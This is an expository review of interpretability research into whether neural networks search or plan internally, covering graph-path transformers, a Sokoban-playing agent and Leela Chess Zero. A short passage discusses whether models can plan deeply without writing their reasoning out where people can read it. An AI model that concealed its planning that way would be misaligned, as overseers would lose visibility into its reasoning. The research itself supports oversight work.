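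Xu and colleagues examined the small transformer's attention, the weights that set how much each part of the input contributes, to find out how it got its answers. They measured what share of the attention on edges went to the correct branch. With k branches, evenly spread attention would give a share of 1/k. The share was close to 1/k wherever the network failed, and well above it where the network succeeded with three or more branches. With four and five branches, attention went to the target in the earlier layers and moved along the branch toward the center in later ones. This suggests that the network traced the path back from the target, but the researchers did not edit the attention to see whether the answers changed.

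With two branches, the share stayed near one half even when the network succeeded. The network may have followed one branch outward and picked the other if it didn't find the target.

The larger models' wrong answers also help show which way they search. A network that explores forward and runs out of steps should still name one of the center's neighbors, since it has already identified the options. One that traces back from the target and runs out should name a node partway along the correct branch. When Qwen 2.5-7B failed on graphs deeper than those it had trained on, 95% of its wrong answers were nodes on the correct branch. Errors like these can push a model's score well below chance even though it has identified the right branch, which can't be seen from success rates alone. Such errors made up a smaller share of more capable models' wrong answers, perhaps because those models had learned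 several strategies, as Xu and colleagues suggest.

### Discovering a strategy and carrying it out

Models trained directly on six-, seven- or eight-step problems never beat chance. But models that had learned five-step problems solved problems of up to eight steps at better than chance with no further training, so models could carry out a strategy at depths where they could not discover it.

The training feedback probably explains this. In a six-step problem, the answer is five edges back from the target. A network that traces back only two of those edges is no more likely to pick the right branch than one that traces none, so training doesn't reward the partial progress.

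Xu and colleagues also trained models to write down each node on the way back from the target. All the language models learned this within about 20 training updates and solved graphs of up to 20 steps almost perfectly. The researchers then taught the small transformer to write out its steps and gradually removed the written steps from its training. It then solved six-step graphs with two branches in a single forward pass, twice the depth it had learned on its own. With three or more branches, it still got no further than three steps.

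In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov, Pawar and colleagues had already trained a six-layer transformer to handle much deeper problems in one forward pass. The edges in their graphs run one way and never form a loop. The network receives a start and a goal and has to output the next node on a path between them. They measured depth by how far a search has to go to determine which first move is right, so a long chain without forks has a depth of only 1.

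They compared three kinds of training data. The first consisted of random graphs, which nearly always had a depth of 1 or 2, and a network trained on them had low accuracy even at depth 5. The second consisted of star graphs with varying numbers and lengths of branches. A network trained on these did reasonably well on more complicated graphs, but less well on the random ones. The third, which they called the balanced distribution, consisted of graphs designed to make simple rules useless, with every depth up to 20 equally common. A network trained on these did almost perfectly on all three kinds.

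Saparov and colleagues then changed individual attention weights to see which ones affected the answer, and altered node names and positions in the input to see what information each weight depended on. In almost all the examples they examined, the trained networks were merging paths. At each node, the network stores a set of other nodes that it can reach or that can reach it. If it has stored that node 1 leads to node 3 and that node 3 leads to node 5, the next layer can add node 5 to the set at node 1. The network does this for all nodes at once, so the sets can double in size at every layer. The researchers did not find this pattern in an untrained network.

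Many merges combined smaller sets than they could have. This helps explain why a network trained on depths up to 12 could handle depths 13 and 14 but nothing deeper, even though six layers of full doubling would have reached much further.

When Saparov and colleagues kept the network at eight layers and increased the maximum graph size, the share of training runs that succeeded fell almost to zero. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger networks found the solution no more reliably than smaller ones. Networks needed fewer layers when they could write out a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before backing up to try another, but they still struggled with larger graphs. In a star graph, by contrast, writing out the path back from the target requires no choices, which may be why Xu and colleagues' models learned it so quickly.

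The two papers' results are compatible if the main difficulty is discovering the computation. Going one step deeper usually means repeating the same computation, so a network trained on both shallow and deep problems can learn it on the shallow ones and extend it. A network trained at one fixed depth has to discover the whole computation at once. But the papers also differ in other ways. Saparov and colleagues' main experiments used 883 million freshly generated examples and let each part of the input draw on every other part, whereas Xu and colleagues' small transformer trained repeatedly on 100,000 graphs and let each part draw only on earlier parts. The extension from five steps to eight is better evidence for the distinction because it comes from the same trained models.

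A theoretical result on a related task also supports starting with shallow problems. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that explores a hidden tree one move at a time and earns a reward only at the goal. The paper proves that training on trees of depth 1 and then depth 2 can teach a transformer a depth-first search that also works on deeper trees. This agent searches by trying branches in its environment, so the result doesn't show how far it could search in one forward pass.

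Xu and colleagues see their results as good news for AI safety. If models cannot plan many steps ahead internally, they have to write out complex plans, which people can read. But a limit on discovering strategies is less reassuring than a limit on executing them would be, because a model might learn a strategy on easy problems and then apply it internally to harder ones.

Models that do reason in writing also have trouble with deep graphs. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* that o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 solved 99% and 96% of the hard problems in an existing benchmark. Those graphs had at least 26 nodes but an average depth of less than about 1.8. On new graphs with depths from 2 to 800, accuracy eventually dropped abruptly. It also dropped on long chains with no branches. A decline with length, which is ambiguous anyway, can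 therefore occur even when there is nothing to search.

### How far a given number of layers can reach

If a transformer traces back one edge per layer, the longest path it can trace grows in proportion to its number of layers. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that mostly works this way. It has six layers and finds paths in 16-node trees, with 99.7% accuracy on new trees. The first layer gathers information about each edge, and the other five can each trace one more step up the tree from the target. The researchers swapped the outputs of these layers between trees in which, by their account, the outputs should mean the same thing. Performance hardly changed for paths of up to five edges.

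For longer paths, the network also traces back from several other nodes in parallel and joins the pieces. If that isn't enough, it falls back on a heuristic that checks the next nodes and whether they are leaves. The mix of methods depends partly on the depth of the problem, which can't be inferred from the network's 99.7% accuracy.

Merging lets reach grow exponentially. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that for every k of at least 3, a transformer with k layers can carry out a depth-first search with a look-ahead of

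1 + 2^(k − 3) steps.

That is 2 steps with three layers, 9 with six and 33 with eight. Before each move, the network checks which unvisited neighbors can reach the target within the remaining steps. It moves to one of those if there are any, and otherwise continues an ordinary depth-first search. Each layer after the third doubles the radius of the check. The check only establishes whether a path exists, so the network may not take the shortest one, and looking further ahead does not guarantee a faster search in the worst case.

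Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, derived an even faster rate for the simpler question of whether any path connects two nodes. Each layer of their simplified transformer can join three paths end to end instead of two, so L layers can solve every graph in which connected nodes are at most 3^L steps apart. They also proved that, if its weights are not negative, the transformer must fail on some graph with a distance of 3^L + 1. In experiments, two-layer networks were at least 99% accurate up to 9 steps and three-layer networks up to 27, and both were unreliable beyond that. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9 steps.

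Xu and colleagues' small transformer learned only three-step problems, far below these limits, and versions with 16 and 32 layers did no better. The original has eight layers, enough for a look-ahead of 33 in Ma and Sojoudi's construction. The construction doesn't apply exactly to this transformer, because the construction allows every part of the input to draw on every other part. It also shows only that suitable weights exist. Ma and Sojoudi do prove that training finds a depth-first search, but only for a two-layer network whose first layer they set by hand.

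Ye and colleagues show how training can lead to a heuristic even when a network could run the right algorithm. They trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes, and the networks were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. But on graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes, the networks got almost none entirely right, even though no path in these graphs is longer than nine steps, which is within the limit. They also failed on graphs made of two separate clusters, each with every node joined to every other.

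The cause was a rule based on counting edges. In random graphs, two nodes that both have many edges are usually connected. Some of the training graphs contained connected nodes too far apart for the network to link, and it could get these right only by using the rule. When the researchers removed those graphs from training, the networks solved the chains and did better on the clusters. A smaller network trained only on graphs well below the limit failed on longer paths that it should have been able to handle. Adding deeper problems to the training data therefore seems to help only up to the depth that the network's layers can support.

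### Only one way back

In a star graph, every node except the center has exactly one predecessor. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) points out that a network can therefore follow the unique path back from the target and reverse it, without searching over paths. The same is true of trees. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) describes finding the path from root to target by first tracing the path back, one edge at a time. Ma and Sojoudi say that trees largely remove the need for genuine search.

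The main objection to treating success on star graphs as evidence of search is that a network that traces back never has to choose between branches, so it looks ahead without searching. Extra branches only add edges for it to ignore, so they don't test how well it handles alternatives. Xu and colleagues' evidence suggests that their models mostly traced back. Their claim that success requires several steps of internal computation still holds, because a star graph offers no shorter route to the answer and there are too many possible graphs to memorize.

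Saparov and colleagues built their balanced graphs to avoid this problem. They start with chains that leave the start node, add a chain that leads into it, and then add nodes with up to three predecessors and three successors each, so tracing back from the goal leads to forks. Success on these graphs is better evidence that a network keeps track of alternatives, especially together with the finding that it merges paths from many nodes at once. But the network only has to identify which first moves can reach the goal, and it never has to choose the better of two routes.

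A butterfly network, a layout that engineers use to connect processors, would make the choices more uniform. A three-step version has four rows of eight nodes, with the nodes in each row labeled with the binary numbers from 000 to 111. Each node in the first row has one edge to the node with the same label in the second row and another to the node whose label differs only in the first digit. The edges from the second row to the third do the same with the second digit, and those from the third row to the fourth with the last digit. Exactly one route leads from any node in the first row to any node in the fourth. The route from 000 to 101, for instance, changes the first digit, keeps the second and changes the third. The experimenter replaces the labels with random names, shuffles the 48 edges, and asks for the first move from a given start to a given target.

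Both options at the start lead to four of the eight targets, so counting edges doesn't help. Every node after the first row has two predecessors, so there are four possible nodes two steps back from the target, and only one is next to the start. A network that follows a single chain back, picks predecessors at random, and guesses if it misses the start would be right 62.5% of the time (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/2). With five steps it would be right 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A network that tracks all the partial routes could stay near 100% with enough layers and memory.

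The natural control is a star graph of the same depth, padded with unconnected edges until its description is as long as the butterfly graph's. A network that solved the padded stars but not the butterflies would be able to follow a chain but not handle forks. To test whether it also compares routes by quality, the experimenter could add edges so that both first moves reach the target, give every edge a length, and ask for the first move of the shortest route. Merging paths would then suffice only if the network also tracked their lengths and compared the totals.

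## Sokoban levels, longer solutions and extra thinking time

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until every box stands on a target. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull. A box pushed into a corner can't be moved again, which makes the level unsolvable unless the corner is a target. Other mistakes take longer to show. If the nearest target lies in the only doorway to a second target, filling it first stops the remaining boxes from reaching the second. Unlike the graph problems, where a network only had to output the right first move, Sokoban requires an agent to play a whole level, often for thirty moves or more, and one early push can make the level unsolvable.

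### An agent with no built-in model

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on 900,000 computer-generated Sokoban levels, each with four boxes on a 10-by-10 grid with walls around the edge. The agent received rewards for putting boxes on targets and finishing levels, and a small penalty for every step. It had no built-in model of how boxes move and no search procedure.

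The agent's core has three recurrent layers, which run in sequence three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, each holding one number per grid square. A layer updates each square using the values at that square and its eight neighbors, with the same weights across the grid. These nine updates can therefore carry detailed information only about nine squares per move, although a pooled summary of the whole grid travels faster.

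The researchers defined planning by behavior. They asked why a network that copied a planner almost perfectly should not count as planning, whatever its inner workings. They looked for three signs of planning: success on new levels, learning from few examples, and better results with more time to think.

The agent solved 99% of new levels, compared with 96% for the best feedforward network, which keeps nothing in memory between moves. Three networks with built-in planning structures solved between 56% and 84%. When the agent trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, compared with 33.5 points lower for a smaller version. On levels with seven boxes, the agent's performance fell by only 3.5%.

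These results are weak evidence of search, because accurate rules also generalize. An earlier agent that simulated future moves with a built-in model lost 34% in the seven-box test, so even an agent that looks ahead can do badly on it. *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024) later compared the recurrent agent with the feedforward network at many points in training. Whenever the two did equally well on ordinary levels, they also did about equally well on harder ones. The recurrent agent's higher final score on hard levels therefore doesn't show that it uses a different method.

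### Extra thinking time

Experimenters give the agent thinking steps by showing it the starting position several times, letting its hidden state update before it can move. Guez and colleagues found that this raised success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues retrained the agent and tested it on 50,000 such levels. Six thinking steps gave the best result, raising success from 76.6% to 81.3%.

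The gain from extra thinking time rules out a purely memoryless policy, which would always choose the same move in the same position. It doesn't rule out heuristics that need several rounds to spread information across the grid. Six thinking steps add 54 layer updates, enough for a signal to cross the board several times.

Guez and colleagues built the medium set from levels that a smaller network failed to solve in ten attempts, with its memory wiped before every move. The set therefore favors levels on which remembering earlier computation helps. They did not define difficulty by depth or branching factor, so the test provides little evidence about how the benefit depends on either.

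Six thinking steps let the agent solve 6.9% of levels that it otherwise failed, but it failed 2.2% that it otherwise solved. On the newly solved levels, it put the first three boxes on targets later than it did without the extra time, and the last one sooner. On one of these levels, the agent without extra time began by pushing a box one square to the right. When it went back to another box, a third could no longer reach its target. With six thinking steps, it pushed the boxes in an order that worked. Extra time seems to help mainly by preventing such greedy openings.

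The lost levels are hard to explain if the agent searches exhaustively with an exact model, because such a search should never do worse with a larger budget. But they don't rule out that the Sokoban agent searches, since MuZero also got worse with more search on new mazes, because of errors in its learned model.

The benefit of extra thinking time appeared within the first 70 million of 2 billion training steps. After that, it kept growing on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that it shrank because the agent's heuristics improved and the agent got better at finding time to think on its own.

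### Pacing before the first pushes

The trained agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on the medium levels. Most started within the first five moves, when a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The researchers suspected that the agent was circling to gain time for its internal computation.

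Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the circles it walked early on. When the agent was about to walk in a circle, the researchers made it stand still for the same number of steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, its next 30 or more moves were exactly those it would have made after the circle. The researchers also trained new agents with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often these agents did so instead of circling, while the total time spent on both stayed roughly constant.

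A simpler explanation is that the agent dithers when two options seem equally good. On a handmade level with two equal routes, it took three steps to the right, came back and went left. A probe also found little sign that the network represents whether it is in a cycle. Some cycles may well be accidents of this kind, but the behavior of agents that could stand still with little penalty suggests that training rewarded most of the delay. Either way, pacing indicates that the agent's moves depend on a computation that takes time, but doesn't show what that computation is.

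### Solution length and the work of A*

If extra time allows a deeper search, levels that need more search should need more thinking steps. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues measured each level's difficulty with A*, an algorithm that always extends the partial solution with the lowest sum of moves made and estimated moves remaining. They estimated the remaining moves by adding up the distance from each box to its nearest target, ignoring walls and other boxes. A* expands a node, which in Sokoban is a complete arrangement of the player and all the boxes, by working out every arrangement that one move can produce.

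The length of a level's shortest solution rose with the number of thinking steps at which the agent first solved the level. The number of nodes A* expanded was only weakly related to the number of thinking steps, and the relationship was noisy for levels that needed few steps. A smaller version of the agent also benefited from thinking steps, but the levels it newly solved with more steps did not have longer solutions.

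If the network expanded 1,000 nodes in each thinking step, in the same order as A*, it would need ten steps for a level on which A* expands 10,000 nodes and a thousand steps for one on which A* expands a million. The weak relationship counts against this hypothesis and similar ones, in which the network works through whole-board arrangements one at a time, at a steady rate, using an estimate like A*'s of how far each one is from a solution.

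The comparison is compatible with many other kinds of search. The researchers' explanation is that the network uses different heuristics from their A* program. The network could also extend many routes at once, or plan a route for each box instead of listing whole-board arrangements. The amount of work one search algorithm does is a poor guide to how much another does. In the previous section's tree, one program might have to visit 729 leaves while another needed only three rounds. A*'s distance estimate also never exceeds the true remaining distance, so A* has to rule out every shorter solution before it returns one. The agent doesn't need to do this, because it can use any solution that finishes the level in time.

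The link with solution length isn't evidence for search over heuristics either. Any process that draws a route square by square takes longer on a longer route, whether or not it compares alternatives.

### Larger levels and a fading signal

The original agent can't play on larger boards because its output stage accepts only a 10-by-10 grid. Its recurrent core can handle other sizes because it applies the same weights to every square. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues replaced the output stage with small probes that read the next move from the core's activity at each square, then combined the probes' outputs. On medium levels, the new output stage chose the same move as the original 77.9% of the time.

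They then ran the core, without retraining it, on a public collection of levels.

| Level size | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 by 10 | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| One side longer than 10 | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 64 of 484 | 13% |

The decline is hard to interpret because the larger levels may also be harder in other ways. The agent's success on levels as large as 18 by 21 is more informative, because it means the agent can't depend on memorized patterns of the whole board. Local rules that work at every square could still produce this result, just as the wall-follower works in mazes of any size.

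The researchers also built levels in which the agent must push boxes through a long zigzag. These levels are simple but long, so they separate the effect of distance from the effect of the number of choices. The agent solved levels up to 15 by 15 but failed at 16 by 16 and above, however many thinking steps it got.

In *Interpreting learned search* (later retitled *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the failure to a signal inside the network that marks a box's route. The signal weakened with distance and faded out before the route was complete. When they multiplied the weights that maintain the hidden state by 1.2, the network solved zigzags up to 25 by 25. A factor of 1.4 made the network unstable on another large level, where its route got stuck in a loop. An experimenter who had only the success rates might have blamed a limited search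 budget or an unfamiliar layout.

### Routes inside the network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for planning. The agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained another agent of the same design and looked for evidence that it met each condition.

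For the first condition, they trained probes to predict, for every square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Probes given the network's activity did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate during thinking steps.

For the third condition, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for pushing a box, and 200 with a short and a long route for the agent to walk. They then edited the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and the long route as the one to start on.

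| What the edit changed | Agent took the long way | Same test with random edits |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own walking route | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The box's route | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the three layers. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues ran causal interventions on 24,000 positions from standard levels and got similar results for boxes. Both groups therefore have good evidence that the agent represents a plan and acts on it. But a plan alone doesn't imply search. The feedforward network also represents future pushes, and probes can read these pushes about as accurately from it as from the recurrent agent.

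The evidence for the second condition, evaluation, is weaker. On handmade levels, Bush and colleagues saw routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. They compare this to parallel bidirectional search, which works from both ends until the routes meet. In some levels, the network first drew a short route that would have failed, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. In others, it first routed two boxes to the same target, then redirected one of them. Bush and colleagues selected these examples and do not report how often the network corrects a bad plan.

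Bush and colleagues also changed the levels in ways that never occurred in training. The network redrew its routes when a wall appeared across an obvious one. It also drew routes in levels with five or six boxes, and even in levels without a player. They take the last result as further evidence that the network searches for ways to connect boxes and targets. But no box can move without a player, so a process that predicted the consequences of actions should find nothing to plan. The network seems to connect boxes to targets even when there is no player to push them.

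Garriga-Alonso and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network performs no explicit search. They had looked for values attached to different plans and found none. Their probes probably picked up the number of squares the agent would still step on, which almost fully determines the expected reward.

### How the network extends and prunes a route

The same three researchers and Aaron Tucker later studied the network's weights directly and identified 59 of its 96 channels as carrying routes. Many of these channels each represent one direction of movement. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box should move right from that square. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, which lets the network plan for two boxes to pass through the same square at different times.

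Routes begin as short segments at boxes and targets. At each update, the weights extend a segment by one square in the same direction or, more weakly, around a turn. Signals from walls and targets stop the extension. If a route runs into a wall, a negative signal spreads back from the wall along the route and weakens it, so another branch can grow. Different directions at the same square also suppress each other until one remains. The researchers found the same kinds of channels and weights in four more networks they had trained separately.

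The researchers tested these mechanisms by intervening on the network. On a large level, a route growing backward from the target went straight at a junction, turned and hit a wall. The negative signal at the wall then spread back to the junction, and the other branch grew until it reached the box. When the researchers forced the signal at the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad route and continued it through the wall. On another level, a box had two equally good routes. Normally one suppressed the other, but both stayed active after the researchers removed the weights between the two directions.

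The account doesn't explain when the agent interrupts work on one box to move another, or why a small change to an obstacle can change the chosen route.

### Whether this is search

Search, as defined earlier, means choosing among several complete or partial plans by their predicted outcomes. Taufeeque and colleagues think the network does this and call it a mesa-optimizer. The best argument for their view comes from how the network finds a route for a single box. It develops several partial routes at once. Each extension of a route predicts where the next push would take the box, a collision with a wall counts against the route, and the strongest route suppresses the others. When the researchers changed the weights or signals behind individual steps, the network failed as their account predicted.

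The best argument against calling this internal search is that each square just reacts to its neighbors. The network has no single representation of the board as it would look after a series of pushes, and it treats each box separately. It also doesn't seem to grade finished plans by their outcomes. In one experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly drawn routes to the target, one 13 squares long in total and the other 7, each with two squares left to draw. The network chose the longer route because that route's signal arrived more strongly. When they left three squares to draw on the longer route and two on the shorter, it chose the shorter.

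This experiment shows that the network doesn't compare route lengths directly, but the network could still be searching. A search can evaluate plans by whether they work and which one connects first. Breadth-first search also spreads from square to square, and its simplest form ranks routes only by order of arrival. If it started with two half-finished routes, it too could return the longer one.

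The process meets the definition for the route of one box, though its evaluation is crude. The case is much weaker for the level as a whole, because nobody has shown that the network generates different orders of pushes or different assignments of boxes to targets, predicts the resulting boards and compares them. The redirected boxes that Bush and colleagues describe are the best sign that it does, but they could come from a rule that allows only one route to each target. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also found a level on which the agent tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target. Conflicts between boxes cause many of Sokoban's irreversible mistakes, including the one that thinking time prevented in the example above, so the unexplained part of the network may matter most.

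### Levels that could help to decide

One useful set of levels would keep the solution length fixed and vary the dead ends. Each dead end would lead a box toward its target and then stop at a wall, so that A* with the distance estimate would have to explore it. Experimenters would vary the number and length of the dead ends separately and record how many thinking steps the agent needs.

| Account | Longer dead ends | More dead ends |
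|---|---|---|
| Whole-board search, one arrangement at a time | More thinking steps | More thinking steps |
| Routes extended and pruned in parallel | More thinking steps | About the same |
| Local rule that recognizes dead ends at the entrance | About the same | About the same |

This design would sharpen the A* comparison, in which solution length and search size varied together. It could not distinguish route extension from a whole-board search that also runs in parallel.

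That requires levels in which boxes can block each other. Suppose a dead-end corridor has two targets, one at the mouth and one at the far end. If the first box fills the nearer target, the second box can't get in. A network that plans each box separately would tend to make this mistake, whereas one that predicts the whole board should send the first box to the far end. A rule to fill the innermost target first would also solve this level, so the set should include levels in which that order traps another box. Experimenters could then increase the number of pushes between the fatal mistake and the point at which the second box gets stuck, again without changing the length of the solution. A whole-board search should need more thinking steps as this number grows.

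When the agent correctly sends the first box to the far end, experimenters could supplement this behavioral result with a causal test by erasing the second box's route from the network's activity during the thinking steps. If the first box then goes to the nearer target, the network had been using the second box's planned route to choose the first's. If the first box still goes to the far end, a rule about corridors becomes the more likely explanation.

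## Chess puzzles solved in a single forward pass

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine modeled on AlphaZero, combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. The network's policy output gives each legal move a probability, and its value output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The tree search uses both to decide which continuations to explore. Researchers can also leave out the search and play whichever move the network rates highest, so each move comes from a single forward pass. The network must then complete its computation within that pass, whereas the Sokoban agent could continue a computation over several steps.

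The network still plays well. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, cite a bot that used only the policy output and was rated over 2600 on the chess site Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs. Such ratings depend heavily on the opponents. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) mentions another network without search that scored 2895 against people in fast online games but 2299 in a tournament of engines.

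Like AlphaZero's policy network, Leela's learned by imitating the results of tree searches, so it may reproduce a search's conclusions without searching.

Tactical puzzles are a natural test of how far ahead such a network can look. Each Lichess puzzle starts from a position with a single winning move and comes with the best line of play for both sides. The length of that line is a rough measure of depth. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then checkmates on h4. The knight move just loses a piece unless the rook move follows. A move here means one side's turn, so the rook move is the third, although chess players count only the winner's moves and call this a mate in two.

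### Changes that a weaker network overlooks

Many puzzles have a first move that simple pattern recognition would suggest. To exclude these, Jenner and colleagues used a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters to Leela's 109 million. They started with 900,000 puzzles and dropped those in which the weak network gave a substantial probability to any of the winner's moves. They also required that Leela give each of those moves a fairly high probability and that the opponent's reply be easy to predict. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, remained.

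Next, a program generated a few hundred variants of each puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square. It kept only variants in which Leela's probability for the original winning move fell below 10% while the weak network's estimate for that move hardly fell. From these it picked the variant that changed the weak network's preferences least. In the knight puzzle, for example, a black knight on g2 would guard h4 and spoil the checkmate without changing anything around g6.

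The weak network stands in for simple heuristics. A change to the board that affects Leela but not the weak network should involve whatever makes Leela the better player. That could be look-ahead, but it could also be additional heuristics with finer conditions, since Leela is 280 times larger and can store many more of them. The researchers therefore used the altered boards to find out where inside Leela the difference arises.

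### Traces of the third move

Leela's network is a transformer with 15 layers that keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, which allows a precise causal intervention called activation patching. The researchers ran the network on the original puzzle, but replaced the numbers for one square in one layer with those computed from the altered board. If the winning move then lost probability, that square carried information the network needed.

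The square that differed between the boards mattered most in early layers, and the square where the first move lands mattered most in late layers. Both results follow from the network's design. In the middle layers, however, the most important square was often the one where the third move would land (h4 in the example). Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the other 61 squares would have reduced that 50% only to about 37%.

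The second line of evidence comes from attention heads, which move information between squares. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. When the researchers set that connection to zero, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect. The researchers also found heads that follow the movements of knights, bishops or rooks. If the third move is a rook move, blocking the rook heads from carrying information away from its landing square should hide what the rook could do there. In 60% of puzzles with longer solutions, blocking the heads for the piece that made the third move lowered the log odds by at least 1.5, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

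Finally, the researchers trained a probe to read the move two turns ahead from the network's activity. Given the first move's landing square, the probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

Together, these results are strong evidence of look-ahead, but they apply to a narrow set of positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply captures the piece that has just moved, compared with 47% before filtering, and the effects were weaker in the other selected puzzles. In a blog post about the paper, Jenner adds that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions.

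### Patterns that span several moves

A commenter on that post, p.b., argued that the network could have learned multi-move patterns instead. It might first learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the black king is on h8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it would learn exceptions, such as a black knight that guards h4. Patching h4 would hurt this network too, because it also needs information about that square. But it would lack a general procedure. If training had never included a bishop dropping back to block the mate, the network would miss the block, while a system that played through the moves would find it.

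Jenner replied that there is a continuum between these accounts. A rule might cover rook mates on one square, on one file, or anywhere on the board, or it might cover mates by any piece. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle because the same attention heads operated in a broad range of positions.

To separate the accounts, p.b. proposed training a network both to choose moves and to recognize forced checkmates, but leaving one tactical theme out of the checkmate training. A network that looks ahead could still recognize checkmates with that theme by playing through the moves it knows to the mate at the end. Jenner expected the network to succeed on a narrow theme whether or not it looks ahead, because both abilities would share most of the network. He was unsure about a broad theme, such as all mates along the back row. The experiment therefore measures how widely a network generalizes,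 and success alone would not show that it looks ahead.

Altered boards can also serve as a behavioral test. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to mark the best move on a picture of a chessboard. In one puzzle, it chose a rook sacrifice that forces mate in three. When the researchers added a white bishop that allowed the queen to checkmate immediately, it chose the queen move. Across thousands of one-piece changes that altered the best move, the generator's answer after the first step of image generation was the new best move 43.6% of the time and the old one 35.9% of the time. Copying the answer from the most similar training position gave the new best move only 6.7% of the time. This rules out simple recall as the explanation, but a large set of flexible patterns could produce the same behavior.

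### Longer lines and competing lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined the same version of Leela on longer puzzles. Patching the landing square of the fifth move affected the first move in most kinds of five-move puzzle. The effect was strong when the opponent had just captured the player's piece and the fifth move went to a new square, but nearly absent when the fifth move was a recapture. The third move's importance varied in the same way. The head in layer 12 also carried information back from later moves.

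This regularity is evidence that the network does not store a separate pattern for every sequence, because it seems to apply similar operations at different points in a line. Cruz lists exceptions, though, and the evidence is weaker for moves further ahead. At the seventh move, patching had a small effect, and a probe did only slightly better than it did on a random network. Cruz concludes that seven moves is near the network's limit.

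These results do not establish that Leela searches. Jenner and colleagues tested only puzzles with one clearly best line and did not claim that the network compares several lines. Jenner points out that a network could follow one promising line and, if it ends badly, fall back on a move that generally seems safe. Such a network would look ahead without searching. Jenner still strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines.

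Cruz tested whether Leela compares lines of play, using about 600 puzzles in which the network gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each and both moves led to predictable continuations. Patching the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, so the choice seems to depend on where both lines lead.

The comparison may be very simple. Leela gives every legal move a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%, so lowering one move's score raises the probability of the others. The network could score each first move separately, based on that move's own continuation, and leave the comparison to the output stage. This would still be a shallow search if the scores reflected predicted outcomes. But the scores could also come from patterns that include the third move's square, and Cruz acknowledges being unable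 to tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

A newer Leela network also appears to process competing moves separately. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks the network's activity down into thousands of simpler features and identifies the 100 that most influenced each of its top two moves. On average, only 7% of the features in the two sets combined appeared in both. Disabling features in one set affected later features in that set much more than those in the other. Both results fit a network that evaluates two lines in parallel, but they also fit one with separate pattern detectors for different moves.

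### A test on composed problems

*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a September 2024 LessWrong post by p.b., reports tests of Leela on chess compositions, which are positions invented as puzzles. These often look unlike positions from real games, so learned patterns should be less useful. After removing problems with unusual rules, faulty solutions or several winning moves, p.b. had 1,895 left, including 1,274 in which White mates in fewer than ten moves. Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half.

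p.b. reasoned that if Leela found these moves by calculating, it should do worse on longer mates, as people do. Its estimated chance of winning should also rise sharply when it finds a mate.

| Measure | Expected from calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mates solved | Lower for longer mates | Higher, overall, for longer mates |
| Estimated chance of winning in solved mates | Lower for longer mates | About 40% at all lengths |
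| Estimated chance of winning, solved versus unsolved | Much higher when solved | About 40% versus 30% |
| Effect of having fewer pieces than the opponent | Small once the win is found | Estimate fell to zero at a large disadvantage |

The post concludes that deliberate calculation cannot account for a substantial part of Leela's success, although look-ahead may occasionally contribute.

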